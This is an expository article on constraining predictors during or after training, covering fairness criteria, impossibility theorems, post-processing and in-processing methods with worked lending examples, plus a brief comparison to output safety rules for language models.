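# Constraining a Predictor During Training or Afterwards: Fairness and Safety

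## What it means to put a constraint on a predictor

A predictor is a rule, usually learned by a computer from past cases, that maps facts about a case to a score or a decision. Banks use predictors to pick borrowers, courts use them to estimate who will be arrested again, and doctors use them to estimate who is ill. Users often want a predictor to meet a constraint, which is a condition besides accuracy, such as turning away good applicants from one group no more often than from another. Developers can impose the constraint while the predictor is learning (in-processing), or train the predictor in the ordinary way and then adjust its outputs (post-processing).

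Consider a lender with 2,000 applicants, half of them from group A and half from group B. Its model gives every applicant a score, a number that the lender reads as the probability of repayment. To keep the arithmetic short, the model uses only three values. The lender approves everyone who scores above a threshold of 80%. In this invented example the counts come out as follows:

| Score | A: applicants | A: repay | A: default | B: applicants | B: repay | B: default |
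|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 540 | 60 | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 120 | 400 | 240 | 160 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| All | 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who would repay, which is 75% in A and 60% in B. The true positive rate is the share of those people whom the lender approves, which is 72% in A (540 of 750) and 45% in B (270 of 600). "Positive" refers to the outcome being predicted, here repayment. The lender therefore rejects 55% of the people in B who would repay, compared with 28% in A. The false positive rate is the share of people who would default but are approved, which is 24% in A (60 of 250) and 7.5% in B (30 of 400). The lender applied the same threshold to everyone, and these differences can arise even if group membership was not an input to the model.

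Lowering the threshold to 50% raises the true positive rates to 96% and 85%, and the false positive rates to 72% and 47.5%. A group's ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic, a name from signal processing) plots its true positive rate on the vertical axis against its false positive rate on the horizontal axis as the threshold varies. Random guessing stays on the diagonal, and a perfect predictor reaches the top left corner. In the example, no shared threshold puts A and B at the same point unless it approves everyone or no one.

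Real credit data look much the same. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) examined 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They found that, among people who did not default, Black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to qualify for a loan under a single cut-off. In practice, a lender would have more trouble finding this out, because it sees repayment only among the people it lent to. De Bodt, Mulders and colleagues point out in *Fairness in machine learning* that rejected applicants are scarce in later repayment data.

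In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, accused the lender, Earnest Operations, of failing to mitigate the risk that its AI underwriting models would cause disparate harm to non-white and non-citizen consumers. "Disparate harm" could be defined numerically in several ways, and a lender that wants to avoid it has to choose one.

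### Four ways to compare groups

Demographic parity is the simplest: every group gets a yes at the same rate.

P(yes | A) = P(yes | B)

The lender fails demographic parity, with approval rates of 60% and 30%. In practice, people set a maximum gap between groups or compare the rates as a ratio. One version, which some scholars tie to American disparate impact law, requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher. The case for demographic parity is that all groups have an equal claim to the good on offer, which is most plausible for jobs and university places. Hardt and colleagues object that a firm could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still pass, so long as the percentages matched. They also object that even a perfect predictor fails when base rates differ. A lender who knew exactly who would repay would approve 75% of A and 60% of B.

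Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, compares only the people who would repay:

P(yes | repays, A) = P(yes | repays, B)

This is the condition behind the complaint about the lender, whose rates are 72% and 45%. It suits decisions where a wrongful no is the main injury. Equalized odds, from the same paper, adds a matching condition for the people who would default:

P(yes | defaults, A) = P(yes | defaults, B)

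so that both error rates are the same in every group. A perfect predictor always passes. The argument for equalized odds is about who pays for the predictor's mistakes, since otherwise the higher error rates may well land on groups that are already badly off. It also gives the lender a reason to collect better data on whichever group it predicts worst. The usual objection is that equal error rates can require a predictor to do worse on some group than it could. A further worry, which applies to equal opportunity as well, is that both criteria take the recorded outcome as the measure of merit. If arrests or defaults themselves reflect past injustice, equal error rates against that record don't repair much.

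Calibration turns the question round. Of the people with a given score s, in either group, a share s should turn out positive:

P(repays | score = s, A) = P(repays | score = s, B) = s

The lender's scores are exactly calibrated within each group. Of the applicants scoring 60%, 180 of 300 in group A and 240 of 400 in group B repay. The argument for this criterion is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. If a score of 60% in group B meant a 50% chance of repayment, a loan officer would have a reason to consider the applicant's group as well as the score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* cites the philosopher Hedden for the view that calibration within groups is the only statistical criterion that fairness requires. It also gives Hu's reply that everybody belongs to many groups at once and an imperfect score can't be calibrated for all of them,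 so a score has the same meaning only across the groups somebody thought to check.

Calibration differs from the other three constraints because ordinary training tends to produce it. The best possible score from a given set of facts x is the true probability of the outcome given those facts, P(Y = 1 | X = x), where Y = 1 stands for a positive outcome. This is the Bayes-optimal score, and no other score from the same facts has a smaller average squared error. It still makes errors, since people with identical files can behave differently, and a developer with limited data can only approximate it. But when the facts include a person's group, or allow a good guess at it, the Bayes-optimal score is calibrated in every group, so a model that comes close to it also comes close to calibration. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a standard model on census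 data from California, Texas and Florida to predict income, with no fairness constraint, and found its scores nearly calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for men and women. Requiring calibration therefore often changes a model little, while requiring demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds usually forces a change.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly labelled high-risk. These errors are false positives, since "positive" here means reoffending, and a high rate of them harms defendants. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk label predicted reoffending equally well in both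 groups, and both sides' figures were correct.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that the conflict seen in COMPAS applies to risk scores in general. They required that scores be calibrated within each group, that positive cases have the same average score in every group, and that negative cases do too. The last two conditions are a version of equalized odds for scores. All three can hold together only if base rates are equal across groups or prediction is perfect.

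The proof fits the lender's table. Calibration fixes the sum of all scores in a group: it must equal the number of people who repay, 750 in A and 600 in B. Let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of defaulters, and suppose both groups share them. Then

750y + 250x = 750 in group A, so x = 3(1 − y)

600y + 400x = 600 in group B, so x = 1.5(1 − y)

and both equations hold only when y = 1 and x = 0. Every repayer scores 100% and every defaulter zero. With equal base rates the two equations would be the same one, and the conflict would disappear. Nor does a little slack get round the theorem, since Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the three conditions can nearly hold only where base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

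For yes/no decisions, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached the same place by a single equation. Write p for the base rate, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value, the share of approved applicants who do repay. Then in any group

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

At the lender's 80% threshold, PPV is 90% in both groups. The equation gives a false positive rate of 3 × 1/9 × 72% = 24% in A and 1.5 × 1/9 × 45% = 7.5% in B, matching the table. With PPV equal, the false positive rate has to be a third of the true positive rate in A and a sixth of it in B, so the two groups cannot have the same values for both rates unless the lender approves nobody. Chouldechova used COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, in which 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Given those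 base rates, and labels equally predictive for both groups, at least one error rate had to differ between the groups.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score can satisfy more than one of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration, if each has to hold for the whole range of scores. It also proves that no finite checklist of criteria certifies a model as fair, because wherever the groups' data differ, some criterion not on the list fails.

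A score's total unfairness depends on its accuracy. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows that, for scores calibrated over the whole population, a weighted sum of the miscalibration between groups and the gaps in average score equals the mean squared error times a measure of how unevenly the groups divide between outcomes. The lender's mean squared error is 0.1665, and group A makes up 55.6% of repayers but 38.5% of defaulters, a difference of 0.171, so the total is 0.1665 × 0.171, or about 0.0285. Because the lender's score is already calibrated by group, the total consists entirely of score gaps. Repayers average 80.4% in A and 69% in B, and defaulters average 58.8% and 46.5%. A more accurate model reduces the total, while a fairness adjustment that reduces accuracy increases it, as long as the adjusted score is still calibrated overall. Gaps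 in opposite directions cancel in the sum, so a small total doesn't by itself mean small gaps.

The theorems are limited in practice because they apply both conditions to the same output. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) instead requires calibration of the score and equal error rates of the decisions that follow from it, and shows that the two are often compatible if the data are informative enough. They are compatible in the lender's case. With some randomising, the lender can approve 56.25% of repayers and 18.75% of defaulters in each group. Approved applicants then repay at 90% in A and about 82% in B, both above the 80% threshold, so a calibrated score can support these decisions. However, the score is coarser, and good payers in A do worse than before.

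The theorems also treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) lets people change their behavior in response to the rule, and finds that equal error rates and equal predictive values can then both hold. The paper shows only that such cases exist, so a lender can't count on being in one.

Someone therefore has to choose which fairness constraint to impose, and the choice depends on how the prediction will be used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates (equivalently, equal true positive rates) for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician reads against one threshold. This seems a sensible starting point, but it leaves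 room for disagreement about the lender, because a refusal hurts an applicant who would have repaid, while a bad loan hurts the bank and often the borrower.

### Where the constraint goes in

A developer can act before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for example by correcting biased labels or removing information about group membership.

In-processing changes how the model is trained, for instance by adding a penalty for unequal rates across groups. The developer needs the training data, group labels for the people in it, and control over how the model learns, but the finished predictor need not use group labels. *Classification* says this approach has the highest potential accuracy because the model learns under the constraint, but any given method typically works only for certain kinds of model.

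Post-processing leaves the model unchanged and adjusts how its scores are used, most simply by setting a separate threshold for each group. It works even when the developer can't see inside the model, such as one bought from a vendor. The developer needs a sample with scores, outcomes and group labels to set the adjustment. In the usual form, the lender must also know each new applicant's group when deciding. Many people object that two applicants with the same score can then get different decisions because of their group.

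### A constraint without groups

Safety rules for language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own, are constraints of another kind. Such a rule might ban working instructions for a nerve agent. It limits what an output may contain and compares no groups. In the notation used above, it has the form

P(output is forbidden | prompt) ≤ slack

for every prompt, with a slack of zero or close to it. Base rates don't enter into it, so the incompatibility theorems have no direct bearing. Checking is different as well. Nobody can tell from one refused loan whether a lender meets equal opportunity, which is a fact about rates over many applicants, whereas a single answer can break a safety rule, and a filter can in principle catch that answer on its way out.

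As with fairness, a developer can impose a safety constraint during training, by teaching the model not to give the dangerous answer, or afterwards, by leaving the model unchanged and blocking the answer. Like demographic parity, a ban on dangerous answers can exclude a perfect predictor, because the forbidden answer may be correct. Imposing the ban in training then teaches the model not to give the most accurate answer it could to some questions.

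## Correcting the outputs after training

Hardt, Price and Srebro, who introduced equalized odds, also showed how to impose it on an already trained model. They call the corrected version a derived predictor. It bases its decisions only on the model's output and the person's group, and sometimes makes them partly at random. The developer can set the correction using totals for each group, without individual records.

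### Adjusting yes/no decisions

Suppose a second lender has bought a classifier, a model that outputs only yes or no. The lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and half of each group would repay. In group A, the classifier has a false positive rate of 0.2 and a true positive rate of 0.8, so it approves 100 of the 500 defaulters and 400 of the 500 repayers. In group B, the rates are 0.3 and 0.6, so it approves 150 defaulters and 300 repayers.

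The lender can't get anything finer than a yes or no out of this classifier. In each group it therefore has two numbers to choose: the share k of yeses to keep, and the share f of noes to turn into yeses. Chance settles which applicants it changes. The group's new rates are

new FPR = k × FPR + f × (1 − FPR)

new TPR = k × TPR + f × (1 − TPR)

As k and f run from 0 to 1, these equations give every pair of error rates that the group can reach. On the ROC plot, the pairs fill a four-sided region whose corners are (0, 0), where the lender rejects everyone; (1, 1), where it approves everyone; the classifier's own point; and the point reached by reversing every decision. Guessing does better than any point below the diagonal, so the useful part of each group's region is a triangle. Its corners are (0, 0), (0.2, 0.8) and (1, 1) for A and (0, 0), (0.3, 0.6) and (1, 1) for B.

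Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the lender needs a point in both triangles. B's triangle is inside A's. If all errors cost the same, the best shared point is (0.3, 0.6), where B already is.

With more groups the drawing gets crowded, and the developer solves a linear program instead. This is a problem of minimising a weighted sum under conditions that are themselves weighted sums, and standard software solves it quickly. Here the unknowns are the four shares, each between 0 and 1, and the lender minimises the expected cost of its errors subject to

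0.2k_A + 0.8f_A = 0.3k_B + 0.7f_B (equal false positive rates)

0.8k_A + 0.2f_A = 0.6k_B + 0.4f_B (equal true positive rates)

The solution leaves B's decisions unchanged (k_B = 1, f_B = 0). In A, the lender keeps 70% of the approvals and reverses 20% of the rejections. Of the 400 repayers in A whom the classifier approved, 280 stay approved, and 20 of the 100 it rejected gain approval, so 300 of the 500 repayers get loans. Among A's defaulters, 70 stay approved and 80 gain approval, so 150 of the 500 get loans.

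| | A before | A after | B throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In practice the lender estimates the rates from a sample, which may be small for the group it is worried about. With 100 repayers from group B, a measured true positive rate of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.05. The lender could equalise the measured rates perfectly and still find a gap of several percentage points among new applicants.

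### Adjusting scores

A score gives the developer more options, because each threshold yields a different pair of true and false positive rates. The developer can choose a separate threshold for each group, but this satisfies equalized odds only where the groups' ROC curves cross, and they may not cross at a useful point.

Randomising between two thresholds gets round this. A lender that uses each threshold half the time ends up midway between their two points on the curve. By varying the odds, it can reach any point on the straight line between them, and so any point in the area enclosed by the curve and such lines, called the convex hull. The developer finds where the groups' hulls overlap and picks the point there with the lowest expected loss. Each group's final rule approves applicants above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and approves those in between with a fixed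 probability. At each false positive rate, the highest true positive rate that all groups can share is that of the group that does worst there.

The lender in the earlier example, whose model gave scores of 90%, 60% and 30%, could use such a rule. Its threshold of 80% implies that it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Its best shared point is then the one already mentioned, where it approves 56.25% of repayers and 18.75% of defaulters in each group. To reach that point, it approves a random 78% of the applicants in A who score 90%, and nobody else in A. In B it approves everyone who scores 90% and a random 28% of those who score 60%. Its profit falls by 40%, and it rejects some applicants in A who score 90% while approving some in B who score 60%.

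Equal opportunity drops the condition on false positive rates, so the lender usually doesn't need to flip a coin. If the score is fine-grained, a group's true positive rate rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its threshold falls. The lender can therefore choose a single true positive rate and find a threshold for each group that produces it, even if the false positive rates differ. A coarse score still requires the coin, because its thresholds produce only a few rates. With the three-value score, the useful thresholds give true positive rates of 72% and 96% in A but 45% and 85% in B.

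Hardt and colleagues also prove that, when the score is close to Bayes-optimal, the derived predictor performs nearly as well as the best predictor that meets the same constraint. They warn, however, that even the best such predictor may be poor. They recommend the procedure only to developers who can no longer improve their features (the facts about each person that the model uses) or get more data.

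### What it costs on real credit scores

Hardt and colleagues used the credit scores mentioned earlier to estimate the cost of each constraint. The Federal Reserve Board had assembled the data for a 2007 report to Congress by matching anonymous credit records with demographic information from the Social Security Administration. The credit bureau TransUnion drew the records in June 2003 and updated them in December 2004.

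Hardt and colleagues compared four groups: Asian, white, Hispanic and Black. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. A score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, corresponds to an 18% chance of default, so they imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers don't default. For that lender, each bad loan costs about 4.6 times what a good one earns. They then worked out the most profitable rule under each constraint.

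| Constraint | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| None (the most profitable threshold for each group) | 100% |
| Race-blind (one threshold for everyone) | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Race-blindness costs the lender almost none of its profit, but it leaves Black non-defaulters at the disadvantage described earlier. Demographic parity reverses that disadvantage and costs the lender 30% of its profit, while equal opportunity costs 7%.

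Equalized odds costs the lender nearly three times as much as equal opportunity, for the reason shown in the two triangles. The scores predict default most accurately for white people. Equal opportunity lets the lender still use that extra accuracy, but equalized odds requires it to classify every group as inaccurately as the group whose defaults are hardest to predict. Under equalized odds the lender also lends more cautiously, so non-defaulters in every group are slightly less likely to get a loan.

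The percentages are not a forecast for a bank, because they count people who fall behind on any account. That is much more common than defaulting on a particular new loan, for which the risk at a score of 620 was only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the more common outcome because it makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds easier to see. The profit figures also leave out the effect of a default on the borrower. The ranking of the constraints is more informative than the exact profit figures, though even the ranking depends on the data.

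### Allowing a small gap

Exact equality is expensive, and few people would call a lender unfair over a gap of one percentage point. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, give a linear program for approximate equalized odds, which they needed in order to compare post-processing fairly with training methods that only approximate the constraint. It gives each group its own point on the ROC plot. Let x_s and y_s be the false and true positive rates of group s, let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of a false positive and a false negative, and let r be the slack. The developer minimises

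c₁ × P(Y = 0) × Σ P(s | Y = 0) × x_s + c₂ × P(Y = 1) × Σ P(s | Y = 1) × (1 − y_s)

where both sums run over the groups, subject to two conditions:

(x_s, y_s) lies in the region that group s can reach, for every group s

|x_s − x_t| ≤ r and |y_s − y_t| ≤ r, for every pair of groups s and t

The objective is the expected loss from errors over the whole population. A finite sample gives a finite number of points on the ROC curve, so each region is a polygon and can be described by linear inequalities. In the two-triangle example, B's region above the diagonal consists of the points with y ≥ x, y ≤ 2x and y ≤ 3/7 + 4x/7. The objective and constraints are all linear, and the solver returns one point per group. The developer then finds the thresholds, and the coin if necessary, that produce each point. Cruz and Hardt have published the whole procedure as a free Python package called error-parity.

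With a slack of 0.05, group A can stop at (0.25, 0.65) instead of (0.3, 0.6). Its accuracy there is 0.70 instead of 0.65, and B stays where it was. The lender now keeps about 78% of A's yeses and turns about 12% of A's noes into yeses. With a slack of 0.1, A's accuracy is 0.75. With a slack of 0.2, the lender doesn't have to change anything, because the original gaps were already within the limit. Since a large slack can leave the constraint with no effect, a lender that says it approximately satisfies equalized odds should state the slack it used.

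Slack can also remove the need to randomise. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, exact equality requires randomising, but a slack of 0.05 lets every group be on the edge of its own region without it. The yes/no classifier doesn't benefit in this way, because it has only one threshold and can reach the points between its corners only by randomising.

### Equality by making one group worse off

In the two-triangle example, exact equality means that a net 100 creditworthy people in group A lose their loans, while 80 people in A who will default get loans and 30 others who would have defaulted lose theirs. Nobody in group B gains anything. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, and think it is a common result of the way the field defines its goal. A developer who maximises accuracy subject to equal rates will equalise them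 in whatever way loses the least accuracy, and where one group is hard to predict, that means predicting the other one worse. For example, a cancer screening clinic could equalise its detection rates by missing more tumours in the group it now serves well.

Philosophers have long raised the same objection to egalitarianism in general. If equality is good in itself, then blinding the sighted would be good in one respect, and most people see nothing good in it. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow that levelling down might sometimes be justified, but they find that developers seldom measure and report what would be needed to justify it.

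The same complaint can be made about equal opportunity. Suppose the lender with the three-value score adopts it and otherwise maximises profit. To raise B's true positive rate above 45%, the lender would have to lend to applicants who score 60%, and it loses money on those loans. It does best by cutting A's rate from 72% to 45%, which means turning away three in eight of A's top scorers. Nobody in B gains a loan, and the lender's profit falls by a quarter.

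*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes requiring equality between groups while keeping each group at least as well off as it would be with no fairness requirement. This rules out levelling down, but whether any solution remains depends on how a group's benefit is measured. If the measure is accuracy, the two-triangle example has no solution, because no adjustment of the outputs can lift B's accuracy above 0.65. If the measure is how many of the people who would repay get loans, the lender can level up by turning half of B's rejections into approvals. This raises B's true positive rate to 0.8, and A loses nothing.

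Mittelstadt and colleagues favour a similar method with a different constraint. They would use group-specific thresholds to bring every group up to a minimum rate, such as a true positive rate of at least 0.8, instead of making the rates equal. In the example, reaching that minimum takes 275 more loans in B, 175 of them to people who will default, and raises B's false positive rate from 0.3 to 0.65. This may leave both B and the lender worse off.

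*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) raises the question of why, if being turned down is the harm, a decision-maker shouldn't select everyone and do without machine learning. A lender has limited capital and a clinic has limited appointments, so they can guarantee a minimum rate only if their resources allow it. These limits also change the moral question a little. When the number of places is fixed, one group's loss can be another group's gain. That is redistribution, which needs a different defence from a loss that benefits no one.

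Hardt and colleagues reply that equalized odds gives the lender an incentive to collect better data. People in a badly predicted group can't improve the model, but the lender can, and equalized odds shifts the cost of the model's mistakes from them to the lender. In the example, suppose better data moved B from (0.3, 0.6) to (0.25, 0.7). B's accuracy would rise from 0.65 to 0.725, and so would A's, since A could move to the same point. This incentive matters a great deal for a small group, because the penalty for predicting it badly doesn't shrink with the group's size.

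This is a good argument for announcing the constraint before anyone builds the model, but a weaker defence of the adjustment itself. Until the lender improves its data, it loses profit and creditworthy applicants in A lose their loans. If better data don't exist, or cost more than the lost profit, the levelled-down rule may be permanent.

### Deciding by coin flip

With this correction, a lender may reject an applicant in A at random even though the model approved her. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) sets out the objections people have to this. The lender throws away information it already has. The applicants in A who lose out are picked at random, so they needn't be the ones about whom the model was least sure. Neither group would choose the result, because A is worse off and B is unchanged.

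Training under the constraint does not remove the need to randomise. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, point out that exact group fairness generally requires randomising if the predictor is to be of any use, and that a leading in-processing method also returns a random mixture of classifiers. They accept that two people with identical features may then get different answers and may well think this unfair. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) gives an example in which no deterministic rule satisfies equalized odds. In one of its experiments, the unconstrained model had a violation of 1.00, a deterministic rule tuned to be as fair as possible had 0.34, and a randomised rule of similar accuracy had 0.03.

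*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) makes a positive case for lotteries. It builds on the philosopher John Broome's idea that people can have claims to a good, which differ in strength and don't vanish when somebody else's is slightly stronger. If two patients need one kidney and their chances of survival are 51% and 49%, always choosing the first gives the second no chance, because of a difference that the model may well have got wrong. A lottery weighted by the strength of claims gives everyone a chance. It also helps when many firms use similar models, because otherwise the same people would be turned down by all of them.

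Jain and colleagues tested a partial lottery on Swiss unemployment records. The task was to give scarce assistance to people likely to stay out of work for at least a year. Half of the places went to the people with the highest predicted risk, and the other half went by weighted lottery to people near the threshold. The share of places that reached people who did stay unemployed dropped by 0.8%.

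Those lotteries are confined to doubtful cases and give better odds to stronger claims. Equalized odds, by contrast, makes a lender with a yes/no classifier overturn decisions in group A without regard to anyone's prospects. The rule with two thresholds is easier to defend, at least when the thresholds are close together, because it randomises only for people between them. But with the three-value score, the rule randomised the decisions for A's strongest applicants. The argument for lotteries also assumes scarcity, so it suits jobs and kidneys better than loans, which a solvent bank can give to everyone likely to repay. Jain and colleagues reject randomising altogether in criminal justice, where the debate over error rates began, because a court is supposed to judge each defendant separately.

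Noriega-Campero and colleagues prefer to collect more information about the people, or the group, whom the model predicts badly. A lender could do this much as an unsure doctor orders another test. The researchers tested the approach on a Mexican household survey, predicting poverty, and on American income data. Both groups had lower error rates than under a randomised rule that met the same fairness condition and used the same total amount of information. Where more information is available, this seems plainly better than randomising, although the group that the model predicts badly then has to answer more questions and give up more privacy.

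### Several criteria at once

The discussion so far covers one criterion at a time, but an organisation may be asked to meet several. The impossibility theorems show that in most cases it can't meet them all exactly, though they don't rule out meeting them approximately. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) extends the linear program above to search for these approximate solutions. One kind of constraint makes the extension difficult.

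Gaps in approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates are all linear in a group's point on the ROC plot. Positive predictive value (PPV) is a ratio:

PPV = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where p is the group's base rate. Jiang and Dobriban deal with this by fixing a target value q and requiring every group's PPV to lie within half the slack of it. Multiplying out the fraction turns the upper limit, for example, into

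p × TPR ≤ (q + r/2) × (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

which is linear again. They solve the program for each q on a grid and keep the best answer. To reach the chosen points, they mix group-specific thresholds with some random decisions, and pick the mixture that flips the fewest.

They ran the method on COMPAS and on ACSIncome, a set of American census records used to predict income, with a slack of 0.05 on four criteria.

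| | COMPAS before | COMPAS after | ACSIncome before | ACSIncome after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in share given a yes | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Gap in true positive rate | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Gap in PPV | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Gap in share of noes that are wrong (not constrained) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

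The four constrained gaps are at or near the limit, and the remaining excess in PPV is within sampling error. Most of the seven- and ten-point losses in accuracy come from constraining all four gaps at once, not from the method, because a rule tuned on the test data itself did almost no better. When Xian and Zhao's method targeted only equalized odds on ACSIncome, its accuracy was 0.78.

Jiang and Dobriban report that their method intervenes in about 6% of COMPAS decisions and 3% of ACSIncome decisions. These figures understate the method's effect because they count only the random flips made after the group thresholds are in place, and moving the thresholds changes decisions too. Changing 3% of decisions can lower accuracy by at most three percentage points, so it could not account for a ten-point drop.

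After the correction, the unconstrained gap in the table widened on both datasets, and negative predictions were much more likely to be wrong in some groups than in others. Jiang and Dobriban tried to constrain that gap as well on ACSIncome, but with a slack of 0.05, often no rule satisfied all the constraints. They doubled the slack to 0.10 and dropped the constraints on approval rates and false positive rates. Accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.57, and the gap in false positive rates, which was no longer constrained, grew from 0.09 to 0.57.

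## Building the constraint into training

A developer who imposes the constraint during training can use the applicant's whole file, whereas a correction made afterwards can use only the model's output and the applicant's group. For example, the developer can make the model rely less on a feature that predicts well in only one group and more on one that predicts well in both. But the constraint makes the optimisation problem much harder, and developers usually solve an approximation of it instead.

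### Penalties and covariance limits

Ordinary training picks a model's parameters, θ, to minimise a loss L(θ), which measures error over the training cases. A developer can add a penalty to the loss:

minimise L(θ) + λ × gap(θ)

Here gap(θ) is the difference between groups on the chosen criterion, and λ, the penalty strength, sets how much extra loss the developer will accept to reduce it. The alternative is a limit:

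minimise L(θ) subject to gap(θ) ≤ slack

Approval rates and error rates are hard to train with in either form. Most training follows gradients, meaning the computer nudges the parameters in whatever direction lowers the objective. An approval rate stays the same until someone's score crosses the threshold, and then it jumps, so it gives the computer no direction to follow. Developers therefore replace it with a smoother quantity, called a relaxation.

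Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, used the covariance between an applicant's group and distance from the decision boundary. Let z be 0 or 1 depending on the group, let z̄ be its average, and let d(x) be the distance, counted as negative for people the model rejects. With N training cases and a slack of c, the problem is

minimise L(θ) subject to −c ≤ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × d(xᵢ) ≤ c

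A covariance of zero means that the two groups have the same average distance. In a linear model such as logistic regression, d(x) is a weighted sum of the features, so the constraint is linear and the problem is convex. This means that a solution that no small change can improve is the best one. The finished model doesn't use z.

Zafar and colleagues also reverse the problem, minimising the covariance subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) × L(θ*), where θ* is the best unconstrained model. With γ = 0.05, an employer accepts up to 5% more loss and gets the smallest disparity possible within that limit. This fits the "business necessity" clause in American disparate impact law, which lets an employer justify some disparity but not more than it needs. A companion paper, *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016), extended the approach to error rates. This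 makes the problem non-convex, so a solver may stop at a solution that isn't the best.

### Retraining with new weights

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found a way to use existing training software unchanged, provided that it can give some cases more weight than others. They start from the Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the error after multiplying it by a number called a multiplier. For equal opportunity with groups a and b, it is

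error(h) + λ × (TPR_a(h) − TPR_b(h) − slack)

plus a matching term for a gap in the other direction. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game. A learner chooses the classifier h to make the total small, and an opponent chooses the multipliers to make it large, which means putting them on whichever constraint the classifier violates. At equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its choice, and the learner has the most accurate classifier that meets the constraint.

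In an example with 100 loan applicants, 40 in group a and 10 in group b would repay, and the other 50 would default. In the first round, the multipliers for the two directions of the gap are equal and cancel out, so the constraint has no effect on training. The resulting classifier approves 32 of the 40 repayers in a and 5 of the 10 in b. The gap in true positive rates is 0.30, which exceeds the slack of 0.05. Each multiplier depends exponentially on a running total of its constraint's violations, and a bound B limits the sum of the multipliers. With B = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the net multiplier on the gap is now about 0.1.

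We can turn that multiplier into weights by measuring everything in errors, each of which adds 0.01 to the error rate. Approving a repayer in group a raises that group's true positive rate by 1/40, which adds 0.1/40 = 0.0025 to the Lagrangian, or a quarter of an error. Approving a repayer in group b narrows the gap by 1/10, which subtracts 0.1/10 = 0.01, or one error. Defaulters don't enter the constraint.

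| | Cost of a yes | Cost of a no | Weight in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers in a | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Repayers in b | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| All defaulters | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The weight is the difference between the two costs. In the next training run, rejecting a good payer in group b counts more than two and a half times as much as rejecting one in group a. The developer then measures the new gap, updates the multipliers and trains again.

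If the gap persists, the multiplier keeps growing, and at 0.4 the weight on group a's repayers reaches zero. Beyond that, approving them is penalized more than rejecting them, so the procedure levels down again by relabelling them in the training data as people to reject. With a multiplier of 0.6, for instance, each of them enters the next run as a defaulter with a weight of 0.5.

Agarwal and colleagues stop when neither side could improve its position by more than a chosen amount, ν. The result is the whole collection of classifiers, and the lender picks one at random for each applicant. A mixture can meet a constraint that none of its members meets. If one classifier has a gap of 0.30 in favour of group a and another has a gap of 0.10 in favour of group b, using the first for a quarter of applicants and the second for the rest leaves no gap. A lender that wants one fixed rule can instead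 train a classifier for each point in a grid of multipliers and keep the best one. Equal opportunity with two groups needs only a one-dimensional grid, but equalized odds with four groups needs a six-dimensional one, which takes too much computation.

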